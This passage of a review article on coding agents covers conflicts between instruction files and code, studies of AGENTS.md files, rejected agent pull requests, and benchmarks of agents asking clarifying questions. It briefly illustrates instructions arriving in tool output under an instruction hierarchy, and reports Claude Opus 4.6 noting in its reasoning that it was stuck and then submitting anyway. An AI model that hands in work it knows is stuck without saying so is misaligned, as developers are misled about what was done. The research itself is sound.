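Here $B_{i-1}$ is the set of responses that the higher-ranked instructions still allow, and $C_i$ is the set that satisfies the instructions at level $i$. If no response is in both sets, the model ignores the lower-ranked instruction. Suppose a user message requires string IDs and a tool returns a page containing the instruction "send IDs as numbers". An ID can't be both a string and a number, so the model should ignore the page's instruction.

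But a handler that contains `task.id` isn't an instruction, so it supplies no set $C_i$ and the formula has no conflict to resolve. Guo and colleagues trained GPT-5-Mini on conflicts between instructions, such as a request to reveal a PIN and a higher-ranked instruction to keep it secret. The training sets that *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts* (2026) reviews also consist of conflicting instructions. Models might plausibly generalise from this training to treating all tool output, including code, as less important, but neither paper tests this.

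A simpler explanation is that even an agent with no ranking at all might follow the instruction file, because models learn to follow instructions and the file may contain the only ones about progress messages. Xu and Wu predicted from their account that agents would follow the file even after noticing the conflict, and that the extra sentence would reverse this. Both predictions came true, but ordinary instruction-following would lead to the same results, since the extra sentence is also an instruction.

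Other evidence helps to narrow down the possible causes:

- **The agent prefers the convention in the file.** Xu and Wu tested each kind of convention in both directions, and agents in Mohammadi and colleagues' trials followed the standard even when it required bad practice. Preference can't explain much of the result.
- **The agent didn't see the code.** Claude Code described the conflict in nearly every run, so this explanation fails there. It is harder to rule out for the 60 Codex CLI runs that neither rewrote the code nor mentioned the conflict.
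- **The harness uses forceful wording.** Claude Code introduces instruction files with a message in capitals that they override default behaviour. Codex CLI has no such message, and its agent followed the file even more often (93.9% of choices, compared with 86.4%). The wording may still have some effect within Claude Code, because nobody removed it and reran the test.
- **The agent follows whatever it read last.** The code usually enters the context after the instruction file, so this would favour the code. Both harnesses also place the user's own file before the project's, yet the sentence in the user's file prevailed.

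Huang and colleagues found more evidence against a simple effect of position. They tested nine older models with conflicting rules in different places. Rules in the system prompt, the project file and the user's request tied for first, although the request came last. Rules in tool and skill descriptions did worse. Xu and Wu cite this as support for their account, but a tool's description is not its output, and here too both sides of each conflict were instructions.

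The best test would keep a rule's wording the same and change only whether it arrives in a message or as tool output. None of these studies did quite that, but two come close. `STYLE.md` was an ordinary project file, so its rules reached the agents the same way the code did, and the agents still followed the rules every time. This seems to be strong evidence that the ranking isn't the whole explanation.

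However, the tasks in that experiment told the agent to reread the standard. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how the company wants its models to behave, says tool output has no authority unless a higher-ranked instruction grants it. A request to reread the standard could reasonably count as such an instruction. Mohammadi and colleagues do not establish whether the source's authority, its form or the reading order made the difference.

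Zhu and colleagues put a code example in the user's message. gpt-6-sol followed the example over the six handlers in all 30 runs, as reliably as it followed the written rule. Sonnet followed the example in only 8 of 30 runs, but followed the written rule in all 30. If only the route mattered, Sonnet should have followed both equally reliably. So for Sonnet, at least, it matters that the instruction is expressed in words, or that it includes a claim to priority. The ranking probably contributes, but these results fit just as well with agents treating code as evidence of what a developer wants and a written rule as a direct statement of it.

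OpenAI's published ranking doesn't require a model to follow an outdated instruction. Under the *Model Spec*, an instruction doesn't apply if the model suspects that it is mistaken. An agent that finds an instruction contradicted by every module has some reason to suspect this, but a new instruction that deliberately changes the convention would also contradict the existing code.

### When the file is ahead of the code

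Suppose, as before, that the task API's team is moving to string IDs, and that it has recorded this in AGENTS.md. The team is leaving the old handlers unchanged for now, because converting them all at once would break existing clients. Every existing handler then contradicts the instruction in AGENTS.md, which correctly states what the team wants.

Zhu and colleagues counted it as a success when an agent followed a rule that all the existing code contradicted, while Xu and Wu counted nearly the same behaviour as a failure. Both choices were reasonable because each team had decided in advance which source represented what the developer wanted. Xu and Wu's agents received only the feature request and the project, and they could not tell from the request whether the file or the code was newer. The 90.1% therefore measures how often agents follow a file over the code, and it would be a good score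 if the files had recorded planned changes.

An instruction file is most useful when it contains something the code doesn't. *Compact Documentation for Coding Agents* (2026) describes an experiment in which a small model added methods to three codebases that relied on an unwritten requirement. A description that stated the requirement helped, but descriptions that only restated readable code made no difference, even for a real file of 423 lines. A planned migration is an extreme example of information the code can't show, so an agent that always followed the code over the instructions would ignore some of the most valuable lines in the file.

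This is the main risk of Xu and Wu's sentence. In the task API, an agent following it would return a number because the old handlers do. The agent would also report the disagreement, which helps if somebody reads the report before merging the code. Xu and Wu tested only projects in which the file was out of date, so their results don't show how often the sentence would lead an agent to undo a migration.

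The sentence might do less damage if the developers wrote explicitly in the project's rule that it takes priority over the existing handlers, as Zhu and colleagues did in theirs. But then the agent would have two instructions, each worded as if it settled the matter. Anthropic warns in its Claude Code documentation that Claude may choose arbitrarily between contradictory instructions.

### Rules for the agent and descriptions of the code

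Part of the problem is that instruction files mix rules for the agent with descriptions of the code. Xu and Wu contrast "Run the tests before you commit" with "We use print for progress messages". The team may stop wanting the rule about tests, but nothing in the code can make it false. An agent can check the line about `print` against the code, and has little reason to obey it if it is wrong. Xu and Wu suggest that model makers should train their models to check such descriptions, which would leave real rules in force.

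This distinction is useful, but the wording of a line often hides it. "Use `print()` for progress messages" is phrased as a command, but it might record a decision the team made yesterday, or it might be a summary of how the code looked two years ago. Some lines contain both kinds of statement. Xu and Wu mention an outdated file for agents at Supabase, a database software company. According to the file, the company's dashboard used version 18 of the React library and agents should skip the patterns of version 19, but the dashboard had already moved to version 19. An agent could have checked the claim about the version, and the rule about patterns had no purpose once that claim was false.

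Detailed instructions are more useful to an agent but go out of date more easily. Anthropic's documentation recommends "API handlers live in `src/api/handlers/`" over "Keep files organized", which is sensible because the vague line gives the agent almost nothing to act on. But only the specific line becomes false if somebody moves the handlers.

Paths in an instruction file are easy to check. Mehtiyev and colleagues suggest that a harness could flag any that don't exist, though they didn't test this. A flagged path wouldn't always be an error, since the file may name a folder that the agent is supposed to create. This kind of check also can't determine whether the team's current choice is `print()` or logging.

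The project's history might settle a conflict between an instruction and the code, because it can show which changed last. The agent would have to check the age of the individual line, not just the date of the file. After the change that made each of the three lines stale, developers edited pyflow's instruction file twice, aghub's four times and cog's 13 times, and left the stale line in place each time.

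## Evidence from projects in use

In most of the experiments so far, researchers had written or altered the requests, and often the whole repositories. Records from working projects show what developers put in instruction files, how often those files are wrong, and what maintainers do with agents' changes. These records are weaker evidence about causes, because the projects chose their own instructions and agents.

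### What developers write down

In *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents*, Zarzycki (2026) checked 22,854 popular, recently active GitHub repositories for an AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md file in the top folder. Of these repositories, 26.3% had at least one such file in October 2026, as did 59.6% of the 89 most popular. Among projects with these files, the median length of the instructions was 818 words.

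Zarzycki used language models to split the files into 341,852 statements and classify them. Almost every project with instructions (98.2%) had at least one rule. Rules about code conventions and quality appeared in 74.4% of these projects, rules about building and running the project in 72.6%, and rules about how the agent should work in 67.3%. The most common specific rule, to check the work before declaring it finished, appeared in about half of the projects. The figures for subjects are rough, because when Zarzycki classified 60 statements by hand, his labels for the broad subject matched the models' labels about half of the time or less, depending on the model.

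An earlier study, *Agent READMEs* (Chatlatanagulchai, Li and colleagues, 2025), collected 2,303 instruction files from 1,925 repositories where agents had contributed. Developers most often wrote about implementation details (69.9%), architecture (67.7%), and build and run commands (62.3%). Only 14.5% covered security, and the same share covered performance. The lack of security instructions matters because agents readily copy insecure code from elsewhere in a project, and a warning makes them somewhat less likely to do so.

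Some of these rules cover preferences that an agent could hardly guess from the program's code. Among files with rules about commit messages (the notes that accompany each saved change), 7.4% forbid crediting an AI tool and 3.5% require it.

Some rules record something agents got wrong, but the files rarely show which ones. *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?* (Ghimire and Damian, 2026) cites a survey in which developers said they changed rules mainly to correct AI mistakes. In Zarzycki's census, however, only 10.8% of projects mention an incident or other evidence for any rule, and 74% of individual instructions come with no reason. About a third of the instruction sets show signs that a tool, another project or an AI agent supplied some of the text. For example, 15.8% contain wording or headings associated with the command that Claude Code and similar harnesses offer for generating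 an instruction file. A rule might therefore be there because an agent failed without it, because the team wanted to prevent a failure, or because a generator added it and nobody removed it.

The missing reasons also make the rules harder to apply. An agent that reads only "Send IDs as strings" can't tell whether the rule still holds once the team replaces the browser client. Adding "because the browser client rounds large integers" would let the agent work this out.

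### How often the files are wrong

In *Context Rot in AI-Assisted Software Development*, Treude and Baltes (2026) looked for instruction files that mention code that no longer exists. They ran an existing checker for outdated documentation on 356 repositories. The checker extracts names of functions, files and other code elements from the instruction file, and flags a name as stale if it finds it in the code from when the file first appeared but not in the current code.

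The checker flagged at least one name in 23% of the repositories, but only 1.27% of the 18,048 names it could verify. The affected repositories typically had one flagged name. Treude and Baltes inspected 50 of the flagged names and found that 32 were stale. Most of the others were ordinary words that the checker had misclassified as code. The checker also misses any name that developers added to the file after its first version. Because of these opposing errors, the researchers treat the 23% as a sign that such checks are feasible, not as a measure of how common the problem is.

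Ghimire and Damian checked 41,090 mentions of files and folders in the instruction files of more than 3,000 projects. Their checking program couldn't find the path in about 5% of the mentions. Many of these paths were examples, or files that a project's own code creates when it runs. After reviewing a sample, the researchers estimated the true error rate at 2.2%. The checking program found every path in 72% of the projects. The earlier guess that most instruction files have a few wrong lines therefore looks too pessimistic, at least for paths.

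Of the real errors, 56% were already wrong when they were written. Some named folders in a planned layout that nobody built, and some seemed to be invented. The rest had become outdated. When developers moved or deleted a path that an instruction file mentioned, they fixed the file in 61% of cases, usually in the same commit. If they didn't fix it quickly, they tended not to fix it at all, as with the outdated lines in pyflow, aghub and cog.

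Both studies probably understate how much will go wrong over time, because instruction files are new. Ghimire and Damian could follow the typical path for only 1.7 months. Neither study checks the kind of statement that misled agents in Xu and Wu's controlled trials, such as "we use print for progress messages".

### Rules that the code has never followed

Ghimire and Damian checked one kind of convention, rules about which parts of a program may use which other parts or outside libraries. In 115 projects, they found 184 such rules that a program could test. The code already violated at least 33 of them (18%) on the day developers wrote them down. In 26 of those cases, all of the code that violated the rule was older than the project's first instruction file.

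In one project, developers told agents not to import MUI, a library of interface components, because "we are actively removing it". The project imported MUI in 132 places when the rule appeared and in 74 at the end of the study, so the migration was still in progress. Developers of another project told agents not to import `encoding/json`, a standard Go library, in business code. That code imported it in 107 places when the rule appeared and in the same number later. The developers may intend to replace those imports eventually, or they may not have known how many there were.

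In either project, an agent that trusted the existing code over the written rule would probably do the wrong thing. Only four of the 184 rules were followed at first and then broken by later code, so when the code contradicted a rule about which library to use, the rule was usually newer. Xu and Wu's experiment covered only the opposite case, in which the code changed after the rule was written. Library rules may not be typical, though, because a team has an obvious reason to write one when it wants to stop using a library.

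Only 14 of the 7,480 later commits to code that the rules covered added a new violation. Five of these were among the 1,728 commits with visible traces of an agent (0.29%), and nine were among the other 5,752 (0.16%). Ghimire and Damian estimate that it would take about 54,000 commits to tell whether a difference of this size is real. The low rates also don't show that agents ignored bad examples in the old code, because a forbidden library would have been of no use in many of those commits.

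### Whether the files help

Two studies from early 2026 ran agents on tasks from real projects with and without an instruction file, and seem to disagree.

Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, built 138 tasks from 12 Python projects whose developers had written instruction files for agents. They tested four combinations of model and harness, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 in Claude Code and GPT-5.2 in Codex. The developers' files raised the success rate by 2.4% on average, and files the agents generated for themselves lowered it by 2%. Both differences are small enough to be chance. Each kind of file raised the average cost of a task by about a fifth.

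Lulla, Mohsenimofidi and colleagues (2026), in *On the Impact of AGENTS.md Files*, had Codex recreate 124 small changes from 10 projects. With the project's AGENTS.md in place, the median run took 70 seconds instead of 99, and the agent wrote 17% fewer tokens. They did not measure whether the changes were correct and only checked that a sample of 50 contained real attempts at the task.

The model probably isn't the reason for the difference, since Lulla and colleagues used GPT-5.2-Codex and Gloaguen and colleagues saw costs rise with GPT-5.2. Several other things could be:

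- **What the studies counted.** Lulla and colleagues emphasise time and output, but most of the tokens in their runs were input. The median total, input included, rose by about 1% with the file. The mean fell by 10%, which suggests that the file mainly shortened a few very long runs.
- **Which files they used.** Lulla and colleagues kept only projects whose file covered conventions, architecture and a description of the project. Gloaguen and colleagues had no such requirement.
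- **Which tasks they used.** Lulla and colleagues limited the changes to 100 lines in at most five files, while the average change in the other study was 119 lines.
- **What the files asked for.** A file that tells an agent to run more tests will make it slower, and one that saves it a search will make it faster.

Gloaguen and colleagues found that agents with instruction files ran more tests, read more files and used the tools named in those files. They used `uv`, a tool for managing Python packages, 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it and almost never otherwise. The instructions changed how the agents worked but didn't help them pass the tests.

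The evidence that instruction files reduce an agent's searching is less clear. Lulla and colleagues suspect that describing the project's structure spares the agent some exploration. Gloaguen and colleagues counted the steps before an agent first touched a file that needed changing, and found that instruction files didn't meaningfully reduce them. They recommend leaving out overviews and writing down only what the agent can't find elsewhere, such as an unusual convention.

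Neither study tests the main reason a developer might write such a convention down. Gloaguen and colleagues found that many of the original requests were too vague to test fairly, so they had an agent rewrite each one as a detailed specification. They then wrote tests meant to accept any solution that met the specification. These choices were sensible for a benchmark, but they removed much of the unstated intent that an instruction file could have supplied. In the task API, an agent that read "send IDs as strings" and one that didn't would both pass a test that accepts either form. The study is therefore good evidence that instruction files don't make agents much better at solving well-specified problems, but weak evidence about whether the files help agents write what the developer wanted when the request leaves that open.

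### Why maintainers reject agents' changes

On GitHub, a contributor proposes a change as a *pull request*, which the project's maintainers review and then merge or close. If agents often misjudge what the maintainers want, that should be evident in the reasons for closing the agents' pull requests.

Ehsani, Pathak and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?*, examined 33,596 pull requests by five agents, of which projects merged 71.5%. They then read the discussions of 600 rejected pull requests. Nakashima, Ishimoto and colleagues (2026), in *Why Agentic-PRs Get Rejected*, did the same for 545 rejected pull requests by agents and 109 by people. *Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated Pull Requests* (2026) covers security-related changes.

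| Study | No reason on record | Reasons closest to missed intent or conventions |
|---|---|---|
| Ehsani and colleagues | 38%, closed without any real human review | Unwanted feature, 4%; agent misread or ignored a reviewer's instructions, under 2% |
| Nakashima and colleagues (agents only) | 69% | Poor choice of design, 0.9%; not in the project's interest, 0.7% |
| *Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated Pull Requests* | 38.8% | Code style or formatting, 3.7%; conflict with the project's direction, 2.3% |

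The figures in the last column are low, but they are best read as minimums because so many closures were unexplained. Of the rejected human pull requests, 62% also had no stated reason, so a missing reason isn't a judgement on agents in particular. Many of the reasons maintainers did give had little to do with the code. In Ehsani and colleagues' sample, 23% of the rejected pull requests duplicated other work. In Nakashima and colleagues' sample, 2.9% of the agents' rejected pull requests were opened only to try out an agent or another tool.

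Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues (2026), in *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?*, found clear evidence of a mistake by the agent in only 35.7% of 353 rejections. The 364 merged pull requests they also read may be more informative about conventions. In 15.4% of these, a reviewer asked the agent for changes or made them personally before merging. The problems were commonly missing tests, the setup of automatic checks, or conventions specific to the repository, and less often the main function of the code. A maintainer who sees the wrong naming style in an otherwise good change will probably just fix it, so the missed convention never appears among the reasons for rejection.

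For *Many SWE-bench Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), the evaluation group METR paid four maintainers of three Python projects to review 296 patches by AI models and give a reason for each decision, without telling them who had written each patch. Nearly all of the patches had passed the tests in SWE-bench Verified. The maintainers also reviewed 47 of the original human fixes, which the projects had merged years before, and accepted only 68% of them. Even after adjusting for the maintainers' strictness, METR estimated that they would not have merged about half of the AI patches that passed the tests.

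The reviewers sorted their objections into failures of the main function, damage to other code, and poor code quality. The last category covers verbose code and generally bad style as well as breaches of the project's standards, so the study has no separate figure for those breaches. It still shows that passing hidden tests doesn't settle whether code is acceptable. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, and its main improvement over Claude Opus 4 was in code quality, so current models may well do better. The agents had only one attempt, whereas a human contributor can normally respond to a review.

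### What a merge shows

A merged change may still not be what the developer wanted. Russo (2026), in *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters*, compared pull requests by agents and people in the same repositories. Projects merged 9.6% of the agents' pull requests within two minutes with no recorded review or comment, compared with 2.9% of the human ones. The developer who started the agent may have read the code before opening the pull request, but the record doesn't show it. A merge like this could easily let through a numeric ID where the team wanted a string.

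Merge rates are also a poor way to compare agents, because projects choose which agents to use and what to use them for. In Ehsani and colleagues' data, projects merged 82.6% of pull requests by OpenAI Codex and 43% of those by GitHub Copilot. But Peralta and colleagues found signs that Copilot and Devin more often worked in projects with stricter checks and longer reviews.

Russo measured how much the project itself matters, using 10,623 pull requests by agents and 36,102 by people in 280 repositories. The main outcome was $y_{ij}$, the number of hours between the opening of pull request $i$ in repository $j$ and its merge or closure:

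$$\log(1 + y_{ij}) = c_{ij} + u_j + \varepsilon_{ij}$$

Here $c_{ij}$ is the value predicted from measured features such as the size of the change and the popularity of the repository. The term $u_j$ is how much slower or faster the repository is than predicted, and $\varepsilon_{ij}$ is the remaining variation among its pull requests. The variance of $u_j$ was 1.09 for agents and 0.62 for people, a ratio of 1.76 (95% confidence interval 1.41 to 2.18). A repository one standard deviation slower than average multiplied a typical wait of several hours by about 2.8 for an agent and 2.2 for a person. When the outcome was whether the project rejected the change, the variance was 2.39 times as large for agents.

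One possible explanation is that some projects make their conventions easier for an agent to infer. Human contributors can learn a project's habits over time, which might reduce the differences between projects for them. The data don't establish this, and other explanations are possible. Agents' pull requests also varied more in size between repositories, and the author decides the size before any maintainer sees the change. So part of the difference probably comes from how developers in each project use their agents.

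Russo tested whether having a written instruction file helps explain the differences between repositories. About half of the repositories had one while the agents were working there, but accounting for this changed the variance between repositories by less than 2.5%. This is evidence that merely having a file makes little difference to how a project receives agents' changes. The analysis can't determine whether a good file matters, because it treated a file of 20 generic lines the same as a careful list of the project's conventions.

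## Experiments on asking the developer

If neither the code nor the instruction file settles a decision, an agent can ask the developer. To test how well agents do this, researchers usually create an *underspecified task* by taking a complete task and removing information the agent needs to tell which result the developer wants. The agent can question a simulated user, normally another language model that has the complete task. The researchers then score the agent's code, its questions, or both.

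The researchers know what is missing, so they can tell whether a question was useful. But scoring by tests works only for gaps with one right answer, so these experiments are more informative about missing requirements than about preferences such as the ID format in the task API.

### Noticing a gap, asking about it and using the answer

In *Ambig-SWE*, Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (2025) measured three steps separately: noticing that information is missing, asking a question that obtains it, and using the answer. They had GPT-4o rewrite the 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified as short summaries that kept the technical terms but dropped most of the detail. GPT-4o also played the user, with access to the original issue and the locations of the files that needed changing. If a question went beyond these, it replied that it didn't have the information.

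The summaries leave out more than developers usually do. The researchers found that even real issues that annotators had judged too vague contained more code snippets, error messages and steps for reproducing the bug than the summaries did. The gaps in the summaries should therefore be easier to notice than most gaps in real issues.

To measure the third step, the researchers ran six models from 2024 and 2025 in three settings. In "Full", the agent had the original issue. In "Hidden", it had only the summary. In "Interaction", it had the summary and the prompt required it to ask questions. Every model solved more tasks with questions than without, by up to 74% in relative terms. Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89% of its score on the original issues, while DeepSeek-V2 reached 59% and Llama 3.1 70B reached 54%. Sonnet 4 took more steps when it asked questions, averaging 75 compared with 65 without.

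Those gains depended on requiring the agents to ask. To test the first step, noticing, the researchers made questions optional and gave each agent either the original issue or the summary. In a neutral prompt, they told the agent it could ask if anything was unclear, and in a stronger one, they told it that asking was critical to success.

| Model | Neutral: asked about a complete issue | Neutral: didn't ask about a vague one | Strong: asked about a complete issue | Strong: didn't ask about a vague one |
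|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 8% | 44% | 3% | 18% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 0% | 81% | 36% | 10% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 0% | 97% | 6% | 66% |
| DeepSeek-V2 | 30% | 31% | 4% | 94% |
| Qwen3 Coder 480B | 0% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 46% | 57% | 93% | 6% |

Only the two Sonnet models told vague issues from complete ones more than 70% of the time under any prompt, where guessing would score 50%. Stronger encouragement to ask made Llama ask about nearly everything but made DeepSeek ask less. Qwen3 Coder never asked, although it solves about as many ordinary SWE-bench tasks as Sonnet 4, so being good at coding evidently doesn't make a model good at noticing what a request leaves out.

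The test counted only questions in the first three turns, because models that don't ask early rarely do so later. This could penalise an agent that reads the code before it asks, as the Sonnet models tended to do when they had to ask. Sonnet 4 averaged four questions per issue, mostly about things it couldn't learn from the code. Qwen3 Coder averaged six and obtained only slightly more information, by a measure that compares numerical representations of the text before and after the answers. Some of its questions were about details it could have looked up. It also sometimes got the file locations from the user and then searched for them anyway, so it failed at the third step even when the second had worked.

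### Which missing information matters

An agent that asks only a few questions has to choose them well. In *Asking What Matters*, Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) studied 112 real issues that annotators had marked as seriously incomplete, and sorted the missing information into six categories. They then removed one to three of these categories of information from complete issues and ran an agent on 700 of the incomplete versions. The agent solved 23.7% of them, compared with 43.8% of the complete versions.

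To estimate how much each category mattered, they used Shapley values, which divide credit for a result among factors by averaging what each one adds to different combinations of the others. Here the factors were the categories still present in an issue, and the result was a statistical model's prediction of whether the agent would succeed.

| Category | Share of total importance |
|---|---|
| Error information, such as an error message | 34% |
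| Implementation details | 18% |
| Software versions and environment | 16% |
| Steps for reproducing the problem | 14% |
| Expected behaviour | 11% |
| External references | 7% |

The uncertainty ranges overlap, so the order is only a rough guide. Still, expected behaviour, the category closest to implicit intent, came surprisingly low at fifth, possibly because most of these tasks are bug reports. An error message helps the agent find the fault and usually makes it obvious that the error shouldn't happen. A request for a new endpoint has no error message, so expected behaviour would probably matter much more there.

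A question about something important is useless if the user can't answer it. The researchers counted a question as answerable if the answer was missing from the shortened issue but present in the original. Answerable questions tended to be about things the user could see or copy, such as an error trace or a version number. Unanswerable ones were often about the program's internals, such as the running order of its middleware, the code that handles a request on its way to the main program. As agents asked more questions, the share that were answerable fell and the success rate levelled off.

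The researchers used these findings to train CLARITI, a small model with 8 billion parameters that only writes questions. The training rewarded questions that the issue didn't already answer, that weren't generic, that the user could answer, and that concerned the more important categories. They tested it on 250 issues, with a separate agent writing the code:

| Who asked the questions | Tasks solved | Questions per task |
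|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 22.4% | 0 |
| GPT-5 | 35.6% | 5.1 |
| CLARITI | 36.8% | 3.0 |
| Nobody, but the agent had the complete issue | 41.6% | 0 |

CLARITI's main advantage over GPT-5 was that it needed 41% fewer questions, since their results differed by only three tasks. When the researchers left out the reward for answerable questions, CLARITI's success rate fell to 24.4%, barely better than not asking at all. Even with that reward, only about 37% of its questions were answerable, roughly the same as for GPT-5, which leaves plenty of room to improve.

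### Counting needless questions too

An agent could obtain every missing detail by asking fifty questions, but no developer would put up with it. Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, therefore score questions in two ways. Recall is the share of the gaps that the agent asked about, and precision is the share of its questions that were about a gap. They combine these into one score:

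$$\text{Ask-F1} = \frac{2 \cdot \text{precision} \cdot \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

An agent that asks 50 questions to fill four of five gaps has 80% recall but only 8% precision, so its Ask-F1 is 14.5%.

The benchmark has 150 coding tasks and 150 database tasks, each with three to five gaps. Some are missing values, some are ambiguous requests, and 22% are contradictions, such as two requirements that can't both hold. Reviewers rejected any gap that an agent could have filled by searching the project or by guessing. The results for the coding tasks were:

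| Model | Recall | Precision | Solved with all the information | Solved when it had to ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 23.5% | 56.5% | 67.3% | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 27.0% | 52.3% | 67.3% | 1.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.2% | 47.5% | 84.7% | 5.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 34.6% | 26.3% | 69.1% | 9.4% |

The last column makes the agents look worse than they are, because an agent must fill every gap to pass. An agent that finds each of four gaps 35% of the time, independently, would find all four only about 1.5% of the time ($0.35^4$). Recall and precision are more informative but still poor. The agents missed most of the gaps, and about half or more of their questions were useless.

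Claude Opus 4.6 did much better on the database tasks, with 61% recall and 54% precision. Without access to the database and the accompanying business information, its recall fell to 11%. Many of the gaps become visible only once the agent has started work, so an agent that asks all its questions before looking at anything will miss them. But Opus 4.6 didn't always ask when it noticed a problem. In 45% of the failures in one category, it wrote in its reasoning that it was stuck and then submitted its work anyway.

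Trinh and colleagues also trained a model with 32 billion parameters, rewarding useful questions and penalising irrelevant or repeated ones. Its recall and precision improved, and training on the database tasks helped with the coding tasks too. This suggests that knowing when to ask is a fairly general skill that models can learn.

Questions can be needless for different reasons, which precision doesn't distinguish. *LHAW* (2026) has separate labels for repeated questions, questions the task already answers, and questions whose drawbacks outweigh their benefits. In *PersonaCUABench* (2026), which tests agents that operate ordinary computer programs, 24% of 609 questions were about a requirement the user had left out, 53% were about one the user had already stated, and 23% were about neither. Some of the 53% were probably harmless confirmations, because in some tasks the user asked to review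 the action first.

*CONTRA* (2026) tries to keep only the questions whose answers would change what the program does. By that standard, the ID format in the task API would deserve a question, because 7 and "7" are different outputs, but the name of a local variable would not. The method had the highest F1 of those compared for all four agents tested.

Another cost is the number of times the agent stops. Li, Wu and Chang (2026), in *ClarEval*, made 2,250 vague versions of short programming problems by removing the goal, removing a condition, or replacing a precise term with a vague one. A scripted user answered the agent's questions. Their efficiency score gives less credit for information that arrives late:

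$$\text{EAR} = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{p \in R}\frac{1}{\log_2(t_p + 1)}$$

Here $P$ is the set of missing details, $R$ is the set the agent obtained, and $t_p$ is the turn in which it obtained detail $p$. A detail obtained in the first turn counts fully, and one obtained in the third counts half. Qwen2.5-Coder and Qwen3-Coder both obtained about 64% of the missing details, but Qwen3-Coder scored about 0.46 and Qwen2.5-Coder about 0.37 because Qwen3-Coder took 1.6 turns on average and Qwen2.5-Coder took 2.4. Qwen2.5-Coder tended to ask one question at a time, identifying what else it needed only after getting an answer. GPT5-Coder asked its questions together and obtained 95% of the details in 1.5 turns.

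This score favours long lists of questions because it counts a turn with six questions the same as a turn with one. CLARITI's results count individual questions. The better measure depends on whether a developer minds being interrupted more than reading extra questions.

Vague terms were the hardest kind of gap for most of the agents in ClarEval. A request to "clean up" some data sounds complete, so nothing prompts the agent to ask what "clean up" means. An identifier such as `clean_data` could easily cause the same problem in existing code.

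### Asking a client before building

In *SWE-Clar*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) used larger tasks and newer models. They based 100 tasks on jobs from the freelance platform Upwork, each of which had paid at least $4,000. The agent receives an incomplete request and a starter project, and can question a simulated client without limit. It must then build the software without further help. GPT-6 Astra did best of the nine models, passing all the tests on 67% of the tasks.

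The researchers varied the help available to two of the cheaper models:

| Help available | GPT-5.6 Luna, tasks passed | GLM-5.3 Flash, tasks passed |
|---|---|---|
| No questions | 6% | 5% |
| Questions at any time, including during coding | 26% | 13% |
| Questions only before coding | 49% | 39% |
| Complete requirements from the start | 75% | 71% |

Surprisingly, agents did worse when they could also ask questions while coding. Li, Wang and colleagues suggest that answers arriving halfway through confused the agents about which of their earlier assumptions still held. The models also explained the requirements less accurately at the end, which fits this explanation, but stronger models might cope better. The result doesn't contradict HiL-Bench, because these agents could inspect the starter project before and between their questions. Together, the two studies suggest that agents should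 read the existing code first, then ask questions, and only then write code.

The agents also stopped asking too soon. By the time they chose to start coding, the client had fully explained only 34% to 54% of the hidden requirements on average, depending on the model. Misunderstanding the client was a smaller problem. When the client had fully explained a requirement, the agents later described it wrongly in 3% to 6% of cases and incompletely in 2% to 15%.

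The prompt for the questioning stage includes the line "Existing source behavior is evidence, not proof of the Client's intended new behavior." This is weaker than the sentence Xu and Wu tested, which told agents to follow the code whenever it disagreed with the documentation. In the task API, an agent following the SWE-Clar line would treat the numeric handlers as a reason to expect numbers but could still ask whether the team planned to change. Every model received the line, so the experiment doesn't show whether it helped. The line was also unusually good advice for these starter projects, because none of them met any of the 512 requirements at the start.

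### Learning from earlier sessions

Developers shouldn't have to keep repeating a preference, such as keeping edits small. *ToM-SWE* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2025) adds a second agent that keeps a record of the developer. ("ToM" stands for theory of mind, the ability to work out what someone else knows and wants.) After each session, the second agent summarises what the developer asked for and seemed to prefer, and merges the summaries into a profile that the coding agent can consult in later sessions.

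To test this, the researchers derived 15 developer profiles from 453 real sessions and paired them with vague versions of SWE-bench Verified issues. GPT-5 simulated each developer from the profile. A developer who dislikes long exchanges might answer only one question, or refuse to answer if the agent asked too many. With Claude Sonnet 4 as the coding agent, adding the second agent raised the success rate from 18.1% to 59.7%. Giving the coding agent a search tool for the old sessions worked much less well, and with Claude 3.7 Sonnet it lowered the success rate from 18.7% to 14.4%. The history seems to help most when it has been turned into specific preferences.

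It is less clear how much of the gain came from knowing the developer. The second agent also raised success from 51.9% to 63.4% on Ambig-SWE, where there were no earlier sessions to learn from, so some of the benefit probably comes from having another model analyze the request. A developer's past preferences don't reveal a bug's details, so part of the gain on the main benchmark may come from knowing how to question each developer without annoying them. If so, the profile makes questions more effective, but the agent still needs to ask them.

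The researchers also had 17 professional developers use the system in their own work for three weeks. The developers accepted 74% of its 174 suggestions as they stood and another 12% after changes. The study had no comparison group, and accepting a suggestion such as "keep your code edit minimal" doesn't show that the resulting code was better. Suggestions did worst when the request was extremely vague, which is when a developer would need them most. A profile can also go out of date, just as an instruction file can.

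### What a simulated user hides

The simulated users in these experiments are mostly idealized. They reply at once, they have the complete requirements, and answering takes them no effort. A real developer may be in a meeting, answer only half of the question, or not have decided yet. In the task API, the person who requested the endpoint might not know that any client program compares IDs strictly.

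Two studies compared simulated users with people, though on customer-service tasks, not programming. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 451 people playing customers in 165 tasks with 31 language models in the same role. The models were too cooperative: they gave all their information at the start, showed little real uncertainty, and tended to change course quietly when the agent made a mistake, while people were more likely to object. This made the agents look more successful than they were with people. The most capable models weren't reliably the most realistic users, so better models won't necessarily make simulations more realistic. The people were following a script, and customers with real problems might behave differently from both.

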